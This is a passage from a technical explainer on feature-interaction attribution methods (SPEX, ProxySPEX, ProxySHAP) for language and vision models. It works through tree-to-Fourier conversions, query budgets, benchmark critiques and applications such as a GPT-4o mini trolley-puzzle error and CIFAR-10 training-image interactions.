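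Butler and colleagues compared boosted trees with a LASSO, a random forest and small neural networks as surrogates. A random forest fits many trees independently and averages them, so no tree is fitted to the errors left by the others. Boosted trees did far better than the other surrogates on a synthetic function with a full hierarchy, and also did best on film reviews.

### The four steps

1. Draw masks uniformly at random, so that each mask keeps each feature with probability 1/2, and query the model on all of them.
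2. Fit boosted trees to the outputs. To choose the settings, split the queries into five parts, fit on four of them and predict the fifth, and repeat with each part held out in turn.
3. Convert the trees into Fourier coefficients and keep only the largest.
4. Optionally, estimate the kept coefficients again by regressing the original outputs on their parity terms. Keep the new values only if they give a lower error on held-out queries.

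ProxySPEX queries the model only in the first step, and those queries can run in parallel. It works with any number of random masks, so a user can stop at 900 or add 500 more, whereas SPEX's designs come in fixed sizes. Butler and colleagues tried tree depths of 3, 5 and unlimited; 500, 1,000 and 5,000 trees; and learning rates of 0.01 and 0.1. Fitting each of these 18 combinations once for each of five held-out parts takes 90 fits per explanation.

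The fourth step corrects a side effect of boosting. Small learning rates and early stopping shrink the trees' predictions towards the mean, so a coefficient read from the trees is often too small even when the trees have found the right set. The refit estimates coefficients for only a few hundred candidates, and it can use all the queries to do so.

Butler and colleagues illustrate the output with a mixed film review in their conference poster. The explanation is a short sum in which "embraces bold visuals" contributes +57, "rarely drags" +41, "undercut impact" −38 and "glaring plot holes" −70.

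### Reading Fourier coefficients off a tree

The third step uses a recursive formula that comes from work by Eyal Kushilevitz and Yishay Mansour in the early 1990s. Gorji, Amrollahi and Krause used it to compute Shapley values quickly in *Amortized SHAP Values via Sparse Fourier Function Approximation* (2024), and Butler and colleagues adopted their procedure.

Suppose a tree splits first on feature i. Let L be the function that the tree computes when i is masked and R the function it computes when i is kept. With x_i equal to +1 for a masked feature and −1 for a kept one, the whole tree is

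t = (1 + x_i)/2 · L + (1 − x_i)/2 · R = (L + R)/2 + x_i · (L − R)/2.

So for any set T without feature i, the coefficient of T is half the sum of its coefficients in L and R, and the coefficient of T with i added is half their difference. A leaf has a single coefficient, for the empty set, equal to the leaf's value. The computation starts at the leaves and works back to the first split.

The tree for the two words splits first on "fails" and then on "never". If the mask drops "fails", the leaves are 0 without "never" and −2 with it, so half their sum is −1 and half their difference is +1. If the mask keeps "fails", the leaves are −2 without "never" and +3 with it, so half their sum is 1/2 and half their difference is −5/2. Combining the two branches gives the last row of the table.

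| Part of the tree | Empty set | never | fails | never, fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch without "fails" | −1 | +1 | | |
| Branch with "fails" | 1/2 | −5/2 | | |
| Whole tree | −1/4 | −3/4 | −3/4 | 7/4 |

These are the same coefficients as those from the defining formula given earlier. The conversion is exact for any tree, so all the error in a ProxySPEX surrogate comes from the fit and from dropping coefficients. For a sum of trees, one converts each tree and adds the results.

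The recursion also limits how many coefficients a tree can have. Each coefficient belongs to a set of features that the tree checks along a single path, so no set is larger than the tree's depth. Gorji and colleagues give an upper limit that grows as 4ᵈ for depth d. Counting the sets directly gives at most 22 for a tree of depth 3 and 342 for one of depth 5. A thousand trees of depth 5 could have up to 342,000 coefficients, although many trees share the same sets.

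Few of these coefficients matter. On the film reviews and captioned images, a surrogate with about 200 of them was as faithful as one with all of them, though 200 is less than one per word for a 512-word review. The squared coefficients show how much of the trees' variance dropping the rest loses, but not how much of the model's variance the trees missed.

### A budget of α · n · log₂ n queries

Butler and colleagues used α · n · log₂ n queries, where n is the number of features and α was 2, 4, 6 or 8. They based this formula on the compressed sensing requirement of roughly s · d · log n, assuming that the number of large coefficients s grows in proportion to n and that the order d stays fixed. They describe the formula as a heuristic because the compressed sensing theorem doesn't apply to trees.

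For 100 features, n · log₂ n is about 664, so the budget ranges from 1,329 queries at α = 2 to 5,315 at α = 8. At 1.7 seconds per query, as in the attention-head study, the queries take between 38 minutes and two and a half hours, compared with 15 hours for SPEX with 256 bins.

| Task | Features per input | Inputs | Queries at α = 2 | Queries at α = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 256–512 words | 20 | 4,096–9,216 | 16,384–36,864 |
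| DROP | 256–512 words | 50 | 4,096–9,216 | 16,384–36,864 |
| HotpotQA | 64–128 sentences | 50 | 768–1,792 | 3,072–7,168 |
| Captioned images | 60–85 patches and words | 50 | 709–1,090 | 2,835–4,358 |

The rule needs relatively more queries than SPEX as inputs get longer, because its query count grows slightly faster than n, while SPEX's, for a fixed number of bins, grows only with the length of its code. For 1,000 features, the rule with α = 8 requires about 79,700 queries, while SPEX with 256 bins uses 43,008. SPEX isn't necessarily the better choice at this length, because 256 bins may be too few for a faithful surrogate. These experiments, whose longest inputs had 512 words, didn't test whether trees keep their advantage on inputs of 1,000 or more words.

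The lower end of the range also limits what the trees can learn. With 1,329 random masks, about 42 keep all five features in a given set. A tree of depth 5 has up to 32 leaves, so each leaf's prediction would be based on about 42 masks. The trees will miss effects that are small compared with the spread of outputs within a leaf.

### Accuracy on four tasks

The film-review model was DistilBERT, a small language model tuned to classify sentiment, and the value function was its raw score for "positive". For HotpotQA and DROP, the value function was the perplexity of the original answer. For the captioned images, the model was CLIP, which measures how well a picture and a text match. The features were the image's 48 patches and the words of its caption. The value function was CLIP's training loss, which is low when the model matches the picture with its own caption and not with the other captions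 in the set.

The main comparison was with a LASSO over single features. ProxySPEX already did better at small budgets, and its lead grew as α rose from 2 to 8, because the LASSO levelled off near the best a surrogate without interactions can do. In the abstract, Butler and colleagues report an average gain of 20% over marginal methods.

They also ran the removal test from the SPEX experiments, in which each method picks the r features whose removal should change the output most. For a LASSO, these are the features with the r largest weights. With interactions the choice is harder, because the effect of removing one feature depends on which others are gone. Suppose three sentences each state the answer, and keeping at least one of them raises the model's score by 4, while two other sentences each add 0.9. Averaged over random masks, each copy of the answer adds 1, because it matters only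 when the other two are masked, which happens a quarter of the time. With r = 2, a linear surrogate therefore picks two of the three copies, and removing them leaves the score the same. The best choice is to remove the other two sentences, which lowers the score by 1.8.

Butler and colleagues solve this problem exactly for the surrogate. They convert the Fourier coefficients to AND terms and give each term a variable that is 1 if all its features are kept and 0 otherwise. A term's variable can be 1 only if the variables for all its subsets are 1, and if it is 0, at least one of the term's features must be masked. This gives an integer linear program, a standard type of optimization problem. With a few hundred coefficients, solving it takes negligible time compared with querying the model and fitting the trees. With 8 · n · log₂ n queries, ProxySPEX found features whose removal changed the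 output significantly more than removing those selected using the LASSO.

The paper is inconsistent about which models produced the question-answering results. The main text lists Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for HotpotQA and Llama-3-8B-Instruct for DROP, while the appendix lists Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with weights rounded to 8 bits, for both. The main text also uses perplexity as the value function, while the appendix uses its logarithm. An 8-billion-parameter model takes more compute per query than a 3-billion-parameter one, and the choice between perplexity and its logarithm changes which interactions exist. The comparison between methods still holds as long as every method used the same outputs, but the R² values can't be reliably attributed to a particular Llama model.

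### What "ten times fewer" compares

ProxySPEX is best known for using a tenth as many queries as SPEX. Butler and colleagues measured this on film reviews and captioned images by counting the queries each method needed to reach the same R². Their poster gives the ratios at three levels of R² for each task.

| Task | Ratio of SPEX queries to ProxySPEX queries |
|---|---|
| Film reviews (DistilBERT) | 12.8, 10.6, 8.6 |
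| Captioned images (CLIP) | 8.9, 9.0, 6.7 |

The average ratio is about 10.7 for the reviews and 8.2 for the images. "Ten times" is a fair rounding for these two tasks, but it doesn't cover HotpotQA and DROP, for which the poster gives no ratio, or the other methods. A LASSO needs fewer queries than SPEX or ProxySPEX to reach its own best result, which is lower than theirs. The ratio also doesn't mean that ProxySPEX matches SPEX's best surrogate on every input with a tenth of SPEX's usual budget, although their 2026 overview says, more loosely, that it "matches the performance of SPEX with around 10x fewer ablations".

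The speedup was smaller than the reduction in queries. ProxySPEX reached the same R² about three times as fast as SPEX with DistilBERT and about five times as fast with CLIP. Fitting the trees takes time, and queries to small models are fast. If ProxySPEX made about a tenth of the queries and still took a third of the time, tree fitting took roughly 70% of its running time on the reviews. With a large language model, queries take nearly all the time, so the speedup should approach the ratio of SPEX's queries to ProxySPEX's.

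For the same number of masks, SPEX is often faster than ProxySPEX, because decoding takes less time than fitting thousands of trees. A user who has a very small model and can run many queries might still prefer SPEX.

### Shapley values from few queries

Converting a surrogate's 200 Fourier coefficients into Shapley values takes at most 200 additions per feature. Butler and colleagues added a comparison with KernelSHAP in the later version of the paper. KernelSHAP is the standard estimator of Shapley values and solves the Shapley regression on a sample of masks.

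They gave both methods very few queries, with α between 0.25 and 1, and measured what share of the ten features with the largest Shapley values each method recovered. For a captioned image with 85 features, α = 0.25 means 136 queries and α = 1 means 545. ProxySPEX had higher recall on both film reviews and captioned images. Recall on the poster ranged from about 0.4 to about 0.7, so even ProxySPEX could miss several of the ten features.

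The test conditions favor ProxySPEX. KernelSHAP fits one weight per feature, so its estimates are very noisy with 136 queries for 85 weights, while boosted trees can ignore features that seem unimportant. With more queries, KernelSHAP's estimates converge to the exact Shapley values, but ProxySPEX's keep whatever error the trees have. That error could be considerable, because Shapley values depend on contexts of every size and the trees are fitted only to masks that keep about half the words. The "true" Shapley values used as the reference are also only estimates from a larger number of queries, because they can't be computed exactly for inputs of this length.

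### Interactions without subsets

Trees should fail when hierarchy is absent, and Butler and colleagues tested this with two synthetic functions, each built from ten random sets of five features. The first, which they call a peak function, has one Fourier coefficient per set, drawn at random between −1 and 1. The second has a coefficient for every subset of each set, up to 311 in total.

The first function is about 30 times simpler by the usual measure of sparsity, but boosted trees performed poorly on it and well on the second. In the peak function, splitting on up to four members of a five-feature set changes nothing, because the resulting groups of data all have the same mean. Only the split on the fifth member makes a difference, and nothing guides the tree to the first four. A LASSO over single features also fails, because every single-feature coefficient is zero.

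SPEX should handle this case well, since its code identifies a set of five features from the set's sign pattern, whether or not the subsets matter. Without noise, 16 bins per family should often be enough for ten coefficients, which takes 1,968 queries for 100 features. Butler and colleagues did not include SPEX in this test.

The peak function is an extreme case, and the conjunctions one would expect in language are much easier for trees. In an AND of five features, each feature's own coefficient accounts for 1/31 of the variance, about 3%. This signal is weak, but with more than a thousand masks it usually stands out from the chance effects of other features. In the branch where that first feature is kept, the remaining function is an AND of four, and each feature accounts for 1/15 of the variance, so the signal grows stronger with every correct split. Parity-like effects, in which each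 change reverses the answer, are harder. For example, if a sentence contains a chain of negations, the words' separate effects may average out to nearly zero over random masks, and the trees may not find the combination.

Testing the trees on held-out queries gives some warning of this. If they can't predict the held-out fifth of the data, the surrogate is not faithful, and Butler and colleagues caution that its interactions may not represent the model's reasoning. A low R² can result from a missing high-order interaction, too few queries or thousands of tiny effects, and the cause can't be identified from the score alone. Even with a high R², the trees may have missed an interaction that explains little of the variance under random masks but determines the output for the intact text.

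They also note that interactions are harder to read than one score per feature, and suggest better visualization and other surrogate models. The ProxySPEX code in SHAP-IQ, published as shapiq, accepts a different surrogate in place of its default trees. By default it reports a Shapley-type index for interactions of at most two features, so users who want the larger sets the trees may have found must raise the maximum order.

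## ProxySHAP: correcting the tree model's errors

ProxySPEX reports the interactions of its fitted trees, which can differ from those of the model under study, and more queries don't always remove the difference. For example, XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees, fits 100 trees of depth 6 by default. An explanation read from those trees would lack every seven-way interaction even if the user queried all 2ⁿ masks. ProxySPEX is therefore not consistent in the statistical sense, which requires an estimator's error to disappear as the data become complete.

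Witter, Liu and Musco (2025) report in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* that KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values more accurately than ProxySPEX beyond about 5n queries. ProxySHAP, which Thies and colleagues introduced in May 2026, keeps ProxySPEX's boosted trees and adds an estimate of their error.

### The interactions of the error

The Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices are weighted sums of the outputs f(S), and the weights don't depend on f. For any surrogate f̂ and any set of features T, it follows that

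index of T in f = index of T in f̂ + index of T in (f − f̂).

The two-word example shows how this works with a surrogate that has no interactions at all, the best linear fit.

| Words kept | f | Linear surrogate | Error of the surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | −1.75 | +1.75 |
| never | −2 | −0.25 | −1.75 |
| fails | −2 | −0.25 | −1.75 |
| never, fails | +3 | +1.25 | +1.75 |
| Interaction index of the pair | +7 | 0 | +7 |

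The pair's index is 0 for the surrogate and 1.75 + 1.75 + 1.75 + 1.75 = 7 for the errors, and their sum, 7, is the correct index. We can compute the second term exactly here because two words have only four masks. With 100 features, we know the errors only on the masks we queried, so we have to estimate it.

### Using every query for every score

One way to estimate a feature's Banzhaf value is to draw random contexts, query the model on each one with and without the feature, and average the differences. Each pair of queries then helps estimate only that feature's value. Wang and Jia instead query random masks and, for each feature, subtract the average output of the masks that drop it from the average output of the masks that keep it. Every mask either keeps or drops each feature, so every query contributes to every feature's estimate. With 1,000 random masks, each average uses about 500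 outputs. They call this method maximum sample reuse.

Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues (2023), in *SHAP-IQ*, extended the idea to interactions of any order. To estimate the index of T from m random masks, one averages

f(S) · (−1)^(|T| − |S ∩ T|) · p(|S| − |S ∩ T|) / P(S)

over the queried masks S. Here P(S) is the probability of drawing the mask S, and p(j) is the weight that the index gives to a context of j other features. For the Banzhaf index of a pair under uniform masks, this simplifies to multiplying each output by +4 if the mask keeps both features or neither, and by −4 if it keeps exactly one. On the four masks of the example, the average is 4 × (0 + 2 + 2 + 3)/4 = 7.

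The estimate is consistent and also unbiased, meaning it is correct on average over random draws of the masks. In tests on film reviews of 14 words and images of 14 regions, SHAP-IQ had much lower error than permutation sampling, but the regression did better for Faith-Shap on the film reviews. The largest budget in these tests was 16,384 queries, the number of possible masks of 14 features.

The noise in sample reuse depends on the size of the model's outputs rather than on how much they change. Suppose a model returns −10 for every mask. No pair of features interacts, but the estimate for a pair averages a random sequence of +40s and −40s, and after 1,000 queries it still has a standard deviation of about 1.3. SHAP-IQ avoids this problem by first subtracting the output of the fully masked input from every output, but large effects of single features still add noise to the estimates for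 pairs.

Witter and colleagues' RegressionMSR subtracts a fitted surrogate instead of a constant. It computes the surrogate's scores exactly and applies sample reuse only to the surrogate's errors, f(S) − f̂(S), so the noise depends on the squared errors. For Banzhaf values under uniform masks, subtracting a surrogate with an R² of 0.9 takes about a tenth as many queries as subtracting the mean output for the same precision.

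On eight tabular datasets with 40n queries, RegressionMSR with trees estimated Shapley values with an average relative squared error of 0.000135. The error was 0.000457 for Leverage SHAP, a version of KernelSHAP with better-chosen masks, and 0.000876 for KernelSHAP. RegressionMSR with trees was the most accurate on seven of the eight datasets, but it did worse than KernelSHAP when there were few queries.

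### Correcting with the masks used for fitting

A surrogate usually fits its training masks better than new ones, so errors measured on the training masks are too small. A correction built from those errors leaves the estimate too close to the surrogate's value. Witter and colleagues avoid this with cross-fitting. They split the queries into ten parts, fit the trees on nine, measure the errors on the tenth, repeat with each part held out, and average the ten estimates. Without cross-fitting, the tree version ran 2.6 to 9.9 times faster, but the error in its estimates was typically 1.8 times as large.

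ProxySHAP uses the same masks to fit the tree model and to correct its errors. Thies and colleagues tried separate sets and got worse estimates. But they tested only a single split, which leaves fewer queries for each step, whereas cross-fitting uses every query for both. A cross-fitted version might do better than either variant they compared. It is also unclear how best to divide queries between the two steps. *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) describes a similar corrected estimator that uses at most 20% of its queries to fit the surrogate and the rest for the correction.

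### Reading an index from the leaves

The other new part of ProxySHAP is a faster way to compute the surrogate's own interactions. ProxySPEX converts each tree to Fourier coefficients, which can take up to 4^depth steps, or about a million at depth 10. ProxySHAP skips this conversion and works directly on the leaves.

Each leaf returns a value c when the mask keeps certain features and drops certain others. Suppose a leaf with c = 12 requires the mask to keep "never" and "fails" and drop "dull" and "slow". Through this leaf, the pair "never" and "fails" has a joint effect of 12 in contexts that drop both "dull" and "slow", and none in other contexts. A quarter of all contexts drop both words, so the leaf adds 12/4 = 3 to the pair's Banzhaf index. The Shapley interaction index gives each context size equal weight, which raises the share to a third, so the leaf adds 12/3 = 4.

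In general, a leaf contributes to the index of T only if its path checks every feature in T. Let a be the number of other features that the path requires to be kept, b the number of other features that it requires to be masked, and u the number of members of T that it requires to be masked. The leaf then adds

- c · (−1)^u / 2^(a+b) to the Banzhaf interaction index, and
- c · (−1)^u / [(a + b + 1) · C(a + b, a)] to the Shapley interaction index.

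These formulas are exact, and computing one interaction takes a single pass over the leaves. Zern, Broelemann and Kasneci published the Shapley formula in 2023, and Thies and colleagues extended the method to a broad class of indices, including Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf. The method is fast for the same reason as TreeSHAP, the standard algorithm for Shapley values of trees. As *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) explains, each path from the root to a leaf acts as an AND function, so the algorithm doesn't have to sum over all subsets of the features.

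On nine datasets, reading the leaves was between 2 and more than 10,000 times faster than going through Fourier coefficients, except for third-order interactions in trees of depth 3, where the Fourier route was sometimes slightly faster. These ratios cover only the extraction step. If each query takes 100 milliseconds, the queries account for most of the running time, so the overall speedup is much smaller.

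The faster extraction also improves accuracy, because it lets ProxySHAP use the full trees. The version of ProxySPEX in the comparison kept only the largest Fourier coefficients, enough to make up 95% of the sum of the trees' squared coefficients. When Thies and colleagues raised this cutoff towards 100%, ProxySPEX's estimates moved closer to ProxySHAP's.

### Why the correction becomes noisy

ProxySHAP draws its masks by first choosing a size from 0 to n, with equal probability, and then a random mask of that size. Thies and colleagues prove that under this sampling, the variance of the sample-reuse estimate for a Shapley interaction of order k is at most a constant times

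- B² · log n / m for single features, and
- B² · n^(k−1) / m for k ≥ 2,

where m is the number of queries and B is the largest absolute value of the function whose interactions we are estimating. In the correction step, that function is the surrogate's error. The theorem assumes masks drawn independently of the surrogate, so it doesn't strictly apply when ProxySHAP reuses its training masks, but it does explain the pattern in the experiments.

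For triples among 100 features, n^(k−1) is 100² = 10,000, so with 10,000 queries the bound reduces to a constant times B². The proof gives an exact expression for the constant, which is about 0.58 here. If the trees are wrong by B on every mask, the correction for a triple has a standard deviation of about 0.76 · B. Most triples probably have interactions far smaller than that, so their corrections add mainly noise.

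The noise comes from rare masks with very large weights. A query that drops exactly three given features is direct evidence about that triple, but the chance of drawing it is only 1 in 16.3 million, so the formula multiplies its output by 166,650. About 99 of 10,000 queries drop exactly three features, and each shifts the estimate for the triple it drops by about 17 times the surrogate's error on that mask.

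The same expression gives the number of queries that would bring the standard deviation down to a tenth of B:

| Order of the interaction | 20 features | 100 features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 760 | 1,050 |
| 2 | 5,800 | 22,300 |
| 3 | 39,500 | 577,000 |

These worst-case figures assume that the surrogate is wrong by its maximum error on every mask, which is rarely true. They still show that the correction needs few queries for single features at either length, and very many for triples among 100 features.

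Thies and colleagues compared the error with and without the correction on 32 tabular datasets. The correction reliably reduced the error for single features. It also helped for pairs on datasets with up to 90 features if the budget was large. But it made the estimates for triples worse on datasets with more than 30 features, even at large budgets. They recommend correcting mainly when n is below 30, and for longer inputs only when the number of queries is much larger than n^(k−1). In their experiments, this meant more than 10,000 queries for inputs of medium length.

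This rule gives up a theoretical guarantee for a lower error. *ShaplEIG* (2026) similarly describes accepting some bias to reduce variance as common practice in estimating Shapley values. For long inputs, ProxySHAP is therefore usually an uncorrected tree surrogate, and it keeps the inconsistency that the correction was supposed to remove.

For Banzhaf interactions, the limit on length may be partly avoidable. When masks are drawn uniformly over sizes, the variance grows as 4^k · √n, and in the experiments the correction for pairs stopped helping at about 35 features with 35,000 queries. But if every mask is equally likely, the general formula in the same paper gives a variance of at most 4^k · B²/m, which doesn't depend on n. For triples and 10,000 queries, the standard deviation is then at most 0.08 · B.

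### The benchmark

Thies and colleagues compared ProxySHAP with ProxySPEX, KernelSHAP-IQ and three sampling methods on 54 datasets with 12 to 1,776 features, explaining 30 inputs from each. They measured relative mean squared error, which is the sum of the squared errors in the interaction scores divided by the sum of the squared true scores, so setting every score to zero would give an error of 1.

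ProxySHAP had the lowest error on most datasets at both small and large query budgets, often by several orders of magnitude. The closest competitor was usually ProxySPEX at small budgets and KernelSHAP-IQ at large ones. For pairs, KernelSHAP-IQ had the lowest error on some datasets with 33 to 36 features once it had enough queries, but it became impractical as the number of features grew. For triples, ProxySHAP with trees had the lowest error in almost every case.

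Replacing XGBoost's defaults with 2,000 trees of depth 3 and a lower learning rate also reduced ProxySHAP's error at small budgets, and at every budget on the datasets with more than 1,000 features. ProxySPEX did not improve with these settings. In the main comparison, both methods used XGBoost's defaults, and ProxySPEX ran without its usual search over tree settings. The comparison therefore shows the effects of the different extraction and the correction, but it may understate how well a fully tuned ProxySPEX performs.

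The choice of datasets also favours trees. Computing true interaction scores by brute force is feasible only up to about 25 features. For 24 of the 25 datasets with more features than that, the model being explained was itself a set of boosted trees, for which the leaf formulas give exact scores. A tree surrogate has an obvious advantage on such models. Thies and colleagues acknowledge this and point to good results on other kinds of model, including neural networks for tables, images and molecules, and synthetic functions with 70 and 90 features. The only text dataset had film reviews of 14 words, so the benchmark is weak evidence about documents with hundreds of words or sentences.

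### Accurate scores and faithful surrogates

The SPEX and ProxySPEX experiments mostly measured R² over random masks, while the ProxySHAP benchmark measured how close the estimated scores were to the true ones. A method can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

Suppose a surrogate for 100 features is exactly right on every mask except the intact input, where it is off by 10. Its R² over random masks is practically 1, because a random mask almost never keeps all 100 features. But each of its Shapley values is off by 0.1, so their total is off by 10, which may be as large as the whole effect they are supposed to explain. Conversely, exact Shapley values had negative R² when used as a surrogate in the SPEX experiments.

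The two measures differ because they weight the masks differently. With 100 features, about 96% of uniformly random masks keep between 40 and 60 of them, but the Shapley value gives contexts of those sizes only 21% of the weight. Many estimators therefore query very small and very large sets, which *ShapleyOG* (2026) calls the "border trick".

For Banzhaf interactions, the two goals are much more closely aligned. The squared errors in a surrogate's Fourier coefficients add up to (1 − R²) times the variance of f, and the Banzhaf index of a set of k features is, up to sign, 2^k times its Fourier coefficient. The squared errors of all the order-k indices therefore add up to at most 4^k · (1 − R²) times the variance. In the two-word example, the linear surrogate misses an interaction of 7, so its squared error on the pair's index is 49, which equals the limit of 16 × 49/67 × 67/16.

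*SHAP values through General Fourier Representations* (2025) proves a related bound for SHAP values, in which the error depends on the average squared difference between the full model and its shortened Fourier version. Such a bound is useful only if the average is taken over inputs that matter for the index, including nearly intact ones, which uniformly random masks almost never produce.

### Explaining image and text models

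Exact scores aren't available for large models, so researchers have to judge explanations by how well they predict the model's behaviour. Thies and colleagues did this for two versions of CLIP on 200 captioned photographs, each with about 60 to 72 features, using between 1,000 and 100,000 model calls. They estimated Faith-Banzhaf scores for single features and pairs, then inserted and deleted features in order of their scores and measured how quickly CLIP's output rose or fell.

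For the same running time, ProxySHAP gave better results than both ProxySPEX and the regression that Baniecki and colleagues had designed for this task. The regression has up to 2,629 weights for 72 features, so 1,000 ordinary queries are too few to determine them. The correction did not improve ProxySHAP's explanations and made the computation take about ten times as long, which fits the recommendation to leave it out for inputs of this length.

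In a separate test on 30 photographs, ProxySHAP also reached a higher R² than the regression at small budgets and needed far fewer model calls than ProxySPEX. These R² values are not comparable with those for SPEX, because they divide the squared error by the sum of the squared outputs instead of the sum of their squared deviations from the mean. The 2024 paper on the Möbius transform does the same. If the outputs had a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, a surrogate that always predicted 5 would score 0.96 by this formula and 0 by the usual one.

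With CLIP, unlike most models, every masked picture can be combined with every masked caption, because CLIP processes pictures and text separately and compares the results only at the end. As a result, 1,000 model calls gave about 26,000 values of f for one version of CLIP and about 279,000 for the other. ProxySHAP was still useful at low budgets in this setting, especially for the version with fewer values per call.

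Thies and colleagues also use ProxySHAP to explain SigLIP-2, a newer model that matches images with text, with 2,048 model calls. This single example shows that the method runs on such a model with a modest number of calls, but it can't establish how accurate the scores are.

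## Interactions among prompt words, training images and attention heads

Researchers have used SPEX or ProxySPEX in four applications to explain a chatbot's wrong answer, trace predictions back to training images, prune a language model and build a readable model of tabular data. One query could be a short call to a chatbot or the training of a whole neural network. The researchers also checked their results in different ways, from experimenting directly on the model to looking at some pictures.

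### A wrong answer to an altered puzzle

In the classic trolley problem, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and pulling a lever would divert it onto a track where it kills one. Language models often fail on altered versions of famous puzzles, so Kang and colleagues wrote a version of the trolley problem without a dilemma. The trolley is heading away from the five people, and pulling the lever may cause you some physical strain. The model must label the statement "You should not pull the lever" true or false. The right answer is "true", but the July 2024 version of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, answered "false" 92.1% of the time.

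The features were the story's roughly 50 words. The value function was the log-probability of "True" minus that of "False", which is about −2.5 for the intact text if the model chooses its answers at those probabilities. Each query called OpenAI's model with some words masked and got a one-word reply. Kang and colleagues don't report how many queries they used for this prompt, but SPEX's designs for texts of this length use between 1,728 and 27,648.

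SHAP gave its most negative scores to the two uses of "trolley". SPEX found a negative fourth-order interaction among the two uses of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever". These are the key words of the original puzzle, and Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may have over-fitted to it.

In a follow-up test described in Butler and colleagues' 2026 overview, replacing "trolley" with "tram" or "streetcar" had little effect on the model's answer, but replacing all four words with synonyms cut the failure rate to near zero. If "near zero" means about 1%, the score rose from −2.5 to about +4.6.

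The synonym test is stronger evidence than a faithfulness score. A surrogate can have a high R² on half-masked texts and still be wrong about the intact prompt, and only one random mask in 16 keeps all four key words. The synonym test used complete, readable sentences, unlike the masked texts used to fit the surrogate, and the model could easily have kept answering "false".

The test still leaves several explanations open. Butler and colleagues give no counts, and their second replacement changed twice as many words as the first. The result would have been the same if "pulling" and "lever" had misled the model by themselves, or if changing any four important words had helped. Replacing only "pulling" and "lever", and then four other words, would distinguish these explanations.

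The results also fit a four-way AND term poorly. Removing either occurrence of "trolley" should cancel such a term, yet replacing both with "tram" had little effect. This is probably because the two words mean almost the same thing, so the model still recognized the puzzle. Unlike masking, replacing a word with a synonym doesn't fully remove it. The test supports the claim that these words matter together, but it doesn't confirm the order or sign of the interaction.

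A single prompt also can't show that GPT-4o mini fails other altered puzzles for the same reason. Kang and colleagues gave the same story to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which answered correctly in only 11.8% of 1,000 attempts. The failure rate was similar, but the interactions differed. SPEX found a third-order interaction among the words "you haven't yet" and a negative one between "trolley" and the story's first word, "A". Deleting the sentence about physical strain raised Llama's accuracy to 20.8%, although that sentence gives a further reason not to pull the lever. Even on the same prompt, an explanation of one model's mistake does not apply to another model. Testing the over-fitting explanation would require many altered puzzles and a synonym test on each.

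### Training images that work together or repeat each other

An interaction can be synergistic or redundant. Kang and colleagues illustrate both with a photograph that a vision-language model described as "A dog playing with a basketball". The parts of the image showing the dog and the ball were synergistic, because together they made this description more likely than their separate effects would suggest. Different parts of the dog had negative interactions because they were redundant, with each part adding less once another was visible.

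Butler and colleagues used ProxySPEX to look for both kinds among the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. Each image is a feature, and evaluating f(S) means training a classifier from scratch on the images in S. The value is the classifier's margin on one test image, the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class.

Each query requires a training run, so this application takes by far the most computation of the four. Butler and colleagues used the outputs of 300,000 networks that Andrew Ilyas and colleagues had already trained, each on half of the training images, for a 2022 study of data attribution. The same networks work for every test image because each network can classify all of them.

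For n = 50,000 training images, n · log₂ n is about 780,000, so 300,000 queries correspond to α ≈ 0.38. The smallest α in the faithfulness tests on text and captioned images was 2, which would have required about 1.6 million networks. The training set contains about 1.25 billion pairs of images, and for any one pair, about 75,000 of the networks were trained on both images.

After fitting the trees, Butler and colleagues convert the Fourier coefficients to Möbius coefficients and use their signs to label interactions. The sign alone doesn't show whether images are redundant, because images from the test image's own class usually raise the margin, while images from other classes usually lower it. Suppose two horse photographs each raise the margin of a test horse by 1 but together raise it by only 1.2. They are redundant, and their coefficient is −0.8. Two dog photographs that each lower the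 margin by 1 but together lower it by only 1.2 are also redundant, but their coefficient is +0.8.

| Training images in the set | Positive coefficient | Negative coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| All from the test image's class | synergy | redundancy |
| At least one from another class | redundancy | synergy |

For each test image, Butler and colleagues report the set with the largest coefficient of each kind. They acknowledge that this rule is a heuristic. For one test image of a frog, it labelled redundant bird images as synergistic, because strong higher-order interactions also involved them. The rule is also unclear for sets of images with opposite effects. If a horse photograph raises the margin and a dog photograph lowers it, a negative joint effect does not show that the two work together.

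Using Möbius coefficients contributes to the problem. A pair's coefficient describes a classifier trained on just two images, but every network in the data was trained on about 25,000, so the trees have to extrapolate far. The Banzhaf interaction index would match the available data better because it mostly reflects training sets of about half the images.

Butler and colleagues applied the method to 60 randomly chosen test images, six from each class. Redundant training images tended to look like the test image. A test image of a horse, for example, depended on a cluster of dog photographs with similar outlines. For a test image of a car, one synergistic set consisted of a low sports car, a boxy yellow truck and a red delivery vehicle with a horizontal stripe. Butler and colleagues point out that the test car shares a feature with each.

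Butler and colleagues checked these interactions only by looking at them, and people easily find resemblances between small photographs. They regard the low α as a sign of efficiency, but they report no R² for these surrogates, so we can't tell how much of the variation in the margins the trees explain. They could have measured this without any new training by setting aside a few thousand of the 300,000 networks as test data. A more direct check of the interactions would be to retrain the classifier without a reported pair, and without each image separately, though this would take many runs to average out the noise of retraining. Butler and colleagues hope the interactions will help people remove redundant training data while keeping synergistic sets, and the retraining test would show whether the interactions are reliable enough for that.

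### Which attention heads to keep

Findings about attention heads are much easier to test, because switching off a head takes no retraining. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 32 layers with 32 heads each. Butler and colleagues studied three groups of three layers (1–3, 14–16 and 30–32), treating the 96 heads in each group as features. They set the outputs of the masked heads to zero and scaled up each layer's remaining output to compensate. If a layer kept 16 of its 32 heads, for example, they doubled its output.

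The value function f was the model's accuracy on the 231 multiple-choice questions about high-school US history in MMLU, a collection of exam questions. Butler and colleagues used the first 120 to measure f and kept the other 111 for the final test. At 1.7 seconds per query, the 5,000 random masks for each group took about two and a half hours. That number of masks corresponds to α ≈ 8, the top of the range in the earlier experiments.

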